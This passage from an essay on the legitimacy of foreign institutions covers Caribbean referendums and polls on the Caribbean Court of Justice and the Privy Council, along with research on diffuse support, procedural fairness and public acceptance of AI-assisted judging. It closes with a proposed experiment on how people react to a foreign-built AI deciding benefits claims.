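Grenada separated the issues in 2016, putting seven bills to its voters, including one on the court, one limiting how long a prime minister could serve and one on gender equality. I-CONnect's *Developments in the Commonwealth Caribbean* reports that none reached the two-thirds majority the constitution requires. The government held another vote on the court on 6 November 2018, and the result was almost the same. Antigua and Barbuda voted on the same question that day.

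| | St Vincent, 2009 | Grenada, 2018 | Antigua and Barbuda, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A new constitution, including the change of court | The change of court | The change of court |
| For | 43% | 44.8% (9,846 votes) | 48.0% (8,509 votes) |
| Against | 56% | 55.2% (12,133 votes) | 52.0% (9,234 votes) |
| Turnout | 53% | 28% | 33% |

The two-thirds rule did not affect these results, because no proposal won even half the vote. But in 2018 most registered voters did not vote. In Antigua and Barbuda, about 17% of registered voters chose to keep the Privy Council and 16% chose to replace it. In Grenada, the figures were 15% and 12%.

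By contrast, all five states that adopted the Caribbean court did so without a referendum. Nobody knows how Barbadians would have voted in 2005, so it would be too simple to conclude that politicians want to leave London and the public wants to stay. Still, the referendum results are evidence against the idea that people will throw out a foreign court as soon as they are free to choose.

### Why the proposals failed

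Antigua's proposal had looked popular two years earlier. In September 2016 the polling firm CADRES surveyed 800 people there, and 30% said they would vote for the Caribbean court and 16% against. The other 55% were unsure, did not plan to vote or would not say (the figures are rounded). Of those who had decided, 65% were in favour, according to The Voice's *Antigua marginal support for CCJ* (2016). Both main parties backed the change at the time. By 2018 the opposition no longer did, and 48% of those who voted were in favour.

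O'Brien blames party politics. He says opposition parties in Grenada and Antigua had the chance to embarrass popular governments, and he quotes the commentator Sir Ronald Sanders, who thought the opposition wanted to give the governing party "a bloody nose". Caribbean voters also reject most constitutional changes, whatever the subject. By O'Brien's count, governments had won only one of the region's eight constitutional referendums since independence, Guyana's in 1978, and many suspect the ruling party rigged it.

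Party loyalty can't be the whole explanation. Grenada's governing party had won every seat in the lower house eight months before it lost the referendum. The seat count exaggerates the party's support, but many people who had voted for the government evidently either didn't vote in the referendum or voted against the court it backed.

Some of them may have distrusted local justice. Grenade, a political scientist at the University of the West Indies, lists opponents' arguments in *CCJ Referenda* (2018). They feared that politicians would interfere with judges, thought the Privy Council's distance made it impartial, and wanted the government to fix the lower courts first.

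Adrian Saunders, who had argued in Nassau for the regional court and was by then its president, gave a similar explanation. He said that people who had sat in stifling courtrooms while judges repeatedly adjourned their cases would find it "instinctively unappealing" to replace a British institution with a Caribbean one. He also thought nobody had done enough to inform the public about his court.

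The reaction Saunders describes isn't irrational, although it is odd given that the same magistrates would hear the same cases whichever court heard final appeals. A voter who has seen the local courts at their worst may want to keep the one part of the system that local politicians cannot influence. Ordinary voters seem to have found this argument, the distance defence, more persuasive than most of the region's constitutional lawyers do.

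Grenade concludes that the 2018 votes had less to do with the court than with political leadership and governance. Global Voices' *The Caribbean Court of Justice loses again* also stresses apathy and distrust. These writers inferred voters' motives mainly from the campaigns and the results. An exit poll could have shown how many voters wanted London's judges, how many wanted to punish the prime minister and how many did not know what the regional court was.

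### Polls in Jamaica

Jamaicans have never voted on whether to replace the Privy Council with the Caribbean court, but 58.9% favoured doing so in a September 2023 poll by Don Anderson, who runs a Jamaican research firm (Campbell (2023), in *CCJ appeal*). Another 23% were opposed, according to The Gleaner (2023), which leaves about 18% who chose neither.

Anderson's firm asked a different question in early 2025. It told 1,201 registered voters that some people thought Jamaica should become a republic first and deal with the court later (Radio Jamaica News' *More support for CCJ and Republic status in a single phase*). More voters preferred making both changes together than separating them, but Francis (2025) reports that a majority were unsure or had no opinion.

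The two results are compatible, because a person can prefer one court to another without caring when the change happens. But they suggest that many Jamaicans don't hold strong views on the subject. Antigua's poll is another reason for caution, because its 65% majority among decided voters didn't last through a campaign in which the parties disagreed. That majority was only a little below the equivalent figure of about 72% in Jamaica's 2023 poll.

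Jamaica's parties already disagree about the final court. A speaker at a parliamentary committee in January 2025 said that some citizens saw the Caribbean court as the People's National Party's court and the Privy Council as the Jamaica Labour Party's, according to the Ministry of Legal and Constitutional Affairs' *Confirmed Minutes Mtg No. 1 JSC on the Constit. Amendment Republic Act* (2025). If so, a Jamaican poll on the courts partly measures party support. The same speaker observed that few people who deal with the justice system begin at the final court. Without direct experience of its judges, people find it easier to adopt a party's opinion of the court than to form their own.

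### Trinidad's appeals

Trinidad and Tobago sends more cases to the Privy Council than any other country, although the Caribbean court sits in its capital. In July, the Trinidad Guardian's *T&T recorded as country with most appeals to Privy Council* (2026) reported that the country had led for the fifth year running, with 36 cases.

These appeals are weak evidence of public confidence, because a litigant who has just lost will usually try any court that might reverse the result. The winner would rather stop but has no say. The yearly totals also vary too much to track public trust. They fell from 39 to 22 to 14 by 2024, then rose to 35 within a year and later to 36. Trinidadians' faith in London is very unlikely to have fallen and recovered that quickly.

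The prime minister, Kamla Persad-Bissessar, has firmly refused to switch courts. When she was last in office, she said she would support the change only if a majority of voters approved it first. Israel Khan, who heads the country's association of criminal lawyers, wants the Caribbean court but does not claim that it is better. He told the newspaper that both courts could deliver justice, and that the only reason to change was "to be totally in charge psychologically and actually of our sovereign state". His argument is an unusually pure case of the standing version of the membership claim. His government has not accepted it so far.

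### The leaked emails

In August 2026 Trinidad's Sunday Express published allegations from emails between judges of the Caribbean court. The allegations included dictatorial management and panel-fixing, and one email reportedly described an increasingly "toxic" environment. The court responded with a statement about its independence and integrity.

Jamaican politicians mostly drew the conclusions they already favoured. The opposition attacked the Senate president's warning against joining the court as "uncaring" (Jamaica Observer's *PNP says Senate president’s CCJ position exemplifies ‘uncaring’ Gov’t* (2026)). Its leader, Mark Golding, found the emails reassuring and said they showed judges who felt free to disagree with the court's president, according to The Gleaner's *CCJ leaks won’t sway PNP* (2026). The Gleaner's reporters had not seen the emails themselves.

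Lloyd Barnett, a constitutional lawyer who used to help run the commission that appoints the court's judges, dismissed the allegations as "a lot of smoke without any true fire". He said that choosing panels is the president's job, and that with only seven judges the same people will sit together most of the time. But he expected opponents to use the story and ignore what happens in other courts. Marlene Malahoo Forte, a former minister who had led Jamaica's constitutional reform, thought the story had already damaged the public's view of the court.

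Barnett had a point about other courts. Leonardo Raznovich's accusation that someone picked the enlarged Privy Council panel of 2004 to secure a result is at least as serious as anything in the emails. But it appeared in a magazine for barristers, so few people in the Caribbean are likely to have read it. People may trust distant judges partly because they don't hear them quarrel. A foreign AI company has the same advantage as long as its internal emails stay private.

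### Two kinds of support

The political scientist David Easton's distinction between specific and diffuse support, from *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965), helps to interpret these votes and polls. Specific support is satisfaction with what an institution does, such as a ruling you like or a grant that arrives on time. Diffuse support is attachment to the institution itself. Easton compared it to a reservoir of goodwill that leads people to put up with decisions they dislike.

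Only the second kind tells us much about acceptance, and only people disappointed by a decision reveal it. If the benefits office surveyed claimants whom the model had approved, it would learn only that they were pleased to get the money. It would learn more from the grandmother, who might say that the refusal was wrong but the office was entitled to make it, or that a foreign machine had no business deciding who her family was.

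Researchers try to measure diffuse support for courts directly by asking, for example, whether it would be better to do away with a court that kept making decisions most people disagreed with. James Gibson, Gregory Caldeira and Vanessa Baird compared answers to such questions in 18 countries in *On the Legitimacy of National High Courts* (1998). People tended to credit their courts for decisions they liked more than they blamed them for decisions they disliked. Satisfaction with rulings and diffuse support were more strongly correlated in countries with older courts, probably because an older court has had time to please one group after another, and each group remembers the rulings that went its way.

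In *Losing, but Accepting* (2014), Gibson, Milton Lodge and Benjamin Woodson found that images of judicial symbols such as robes and gavels also made Americans more willing to accept a Supreme Court ruling they disliked. But after the court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, Gibson found that it had lost some public goodwill, although he had long argued that single decisions rarely do much harm.

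A court shared by several countries seems to have a harder time winning public goodwill. *The Legitimacy of Transnational Legal Institutions* (Gibson and Caldeira, 1995) found that the European Community's court had built up only limited goodwill among Europeans. The Caribbean court faces the same difficulty, and it opened only in 2005. The Privy Council is far older, but it decides so few cases from each country that most families there have never had a case before it.

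None of the Caribbean polls measured diffuse support. Respondents chose between two courts, and someone can choose the Privy Council only because the alternative looks worse. Such support is weak because it can disappear even if the court's own work doesn't change. If Grenada's lower courts became quick and clean, the voters Saunders described would lose their reason to keep the Privy Council. Islanders who accepted a foreign model mainly because they distrusted the officials would likewise lose their reason to keep it if they came to trust those officials.

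AI models also have trouble building up goodwill because vendors replace them so often. Any goodwill the system earns will probably attach to the benefits office or the vendor's brand rather than to a particular model, much as Kenyan mothers trusted the county whose name appeared on the messages.

### A fair hearing

People also judge an institution by how it treats them. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and courts, and about half of them again a year later. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported that their view of legal authorities depended more on whether the procedure had seemed fair than on whether they had won.

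Being heard is a large part of that. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, the experimenter set students a target for a task. Some could give their opinion before he set it, some only after he had announced it, and some not at all. The first group thought the procedure fairest, but the second group still thought it fairer than the third did, even though nothing they said could change the target.

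This can help a benefits office that wants to be fair, but it can also help one that only wants to seem fair. A chatbot that listened patiently to the grandmother and then repeated the refusal might well make her more willing to accept it, but the office would have no more right to refuse her than before.

Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested whether a hearing could do the same for an AI judge. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), they asked Americans to rate the fairness of legal proceedings, and varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the person affected got a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to understand. People thought the human judge was fairer. A hearing and an understandable decision narrowed the gap, and in some circumstances proceedings before an AI judge seemed no less fair than those before a human.

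Participants preferred the human judge mainly because they expected a more accurate result and more thorough consideration of the case. They were less worried about whether the judge could understand a person's point of view. These Americans had not yet used ChatGPT, and people who now rely on AI every day may think it much more accurate. If so, the part of the gap that came from doubts about accuracy should have shrunk. But an objection based on standing would remain however accurate AI became.

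### Judges with computer clerks in Kenya

Kenya's courts have a backlog of about half a million cases, so the country is a natural place to ask whether AI could help judges. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* reports an experiment there with 2,246 people, chosen to represent the population by age, gender and region. They answered in English or Swahili.

Each participant read four short cases in which somebody had violated the letter of a rule but not its purpose, or the reverse. In one, the government has banned motorcycle taxis (bodabodas) from shopping malls to protect shoppers from injury. Martin sees a violent attack inside a mall and rides his bodaboda in to stop it. A court then decides whether he broke the rule.

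The researchers varied whether the court followed the rule's wording or its purpose, and whether it relied on legal research by a human or by "a special computer program". Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the court's decision was legitimate.

| What varied | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Research by a human | 3.51 |
| Research by a computer program | 3.49 |
| Ruling that followed the rule's purpose | 3.59 |
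| Ruling that followed the rule's wording | 3.40 |

The program made almost no difference. By one statistical measure, the results were about 25 times as likely if the source of the research had no effect as if it had one. The only sign of bias against the computer was a small difference, 0.12 points, in a case about sleeping in a railway station.

How the court read the rule mattered far more, and participants seem to have hardly cared whether a machine had done the reading. The averages understate the effect of the court's reading because people preferred opposite approaches in different cases. In the railway-station case, they preferred the ruling that followed the rule's purpose by 0.81 points. In Martin's case, they thought it more legitimate, by 0.29 points, to find that he had broken the rule, although he was trying to stop an attack. A foreign developer might not have predicted that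 preference.

This result supports AI only as an assistant, because a human court still made every decision. Each participant read about only one of the two kinds of research, so none could compare them, and a few words about a computer program are easy to overlook. The people in the stories were also strangers, and participants might have been less relaxed about a program that helped to decide their own case.

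*AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* reports experiments with the opposite result, in which a court's use of AI weakened the moral authority of its rulings. The results may differ because the AI did a different share of the work. The studies may also have asked different questions, since someone can call a decision legitimate and still feel less bound by it. Or Kenyans may be readier to accept help because their courts have a backlog of half a million cases. Running the same experiment in several countries would show which explanation is right.

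### Machines compared with politicians

Many people say they would prefer an AI system to some of their elected politicians. IE University in Madrid asked people in 11 countries whether they would cut the number of members of parliament and give those seats to an AI system (*European Tech Insights*, 2021). About half of the Europeans said yes. Support was strongest in Spain, at 66%, while in Britain 69% were against.

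The Spanish answers fit the pattern in the Caribbean votes and in Miller and Keiser's experiment on traffic cameras, where people's view of the outsider depended on what they thought of the insiders. They don't show that Spaniards would obey an algorithm, because the question gave people a chance to complain about politicians and their answers had no consequences for them.

The national differences also make it risky to apply one country's results to another. A vendor that cited the Kenyan study to reassure a Caribbean minister would be assuming that people in the Caribbean think like Kenyans, and the minister should question that assumption.

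### An experiment on where the model comes from

Neither the Kenyan experiment nor the American robot-court study varied where the system came from. Participants read about a computer program or an AI judge and could imagine that it was built locally. The studies therefore measure what people think of machines, but cannot show whether they think differently of machines built by foreigners.

In an experiment that did so, every participant could read that an AI system had decided the grandmother's claim, and the researchers would randomly vary three facts.

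| What varies | The two versions | Who expects it to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Built on the island, or built abroad | Supporters of the standing version |
| Norms | Follows the island's idea of a household, or a foreign one | Supporters of the knowledge version |
| Appeal | A local official can overturn the decision, or nobody can | Supporters of the accountability claim |

Three facts with two versions each make eight combinations. The most useful comparison is between a local model and a foreign one that both follow island norms. If people rate them the same, their objection to foreign AI was about its norms, and better training could remove it. If people still prefer the local model, their objection was at least partly about standing. The appeal may also matter so much that people stop caring about the other two facts, in which case the island could rent its model from anyone as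 long as it kept a good tribunal.

In the grandmother's case, the island's norm is also the generous one, so people might prefer it only because they want her to have the money. To rule this out, the researchers would need a second case in which the local norm leads to a refusal. Suppose a grown man sleeps in his own hut but eats every meal at his mother's table next door. If islanders count him as part of her household, he would get a grant under the foreign norm but not under the local one. People who really care about local norms should still prefer the refusal.

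Participants should say whether each decision was right and whether the system was entitled to make it, because people can give one of Easton's two kinds of support without the other. The researchers should also ask how much participants trust local officials, and have some participants read about an official instead of a model. If the distance defence is right, a foreign model should get the most support from people who trust officials least.

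The word "foreign" also needs care, because a Jamaican would probably not see an American company, a Chinese one and a university in Trinidad as equally foreign. If the experiment named only one country, it might end up measuring opinions of that country's government.

This requires a fairly large sample. Suppose ratings on a five-point scale typically spread about 1.2 points around their average, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 points. They would need about 1,130 people to test whether origin matters overall. They would need about 4,500 to test whether a local appeal changes the effect of origin by the same 0.2 points, because that test compares one difference with another. Both samples are feasible in Jamaica, but not on an island with a few thousand adults.

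A survey can only measure people's first reaction to a stranger's problem. An office that already used a foreign model could learn more from its own claimants. It could randomly choose half of its refusal letters, add a true sentence about where the model was built, and count how many people in each group appealed. It would also have to ask them why, since Trinidad's figures show that people may appeal because they distrust the first decision, because they trust the next court, or because they lost and appealing costs little.
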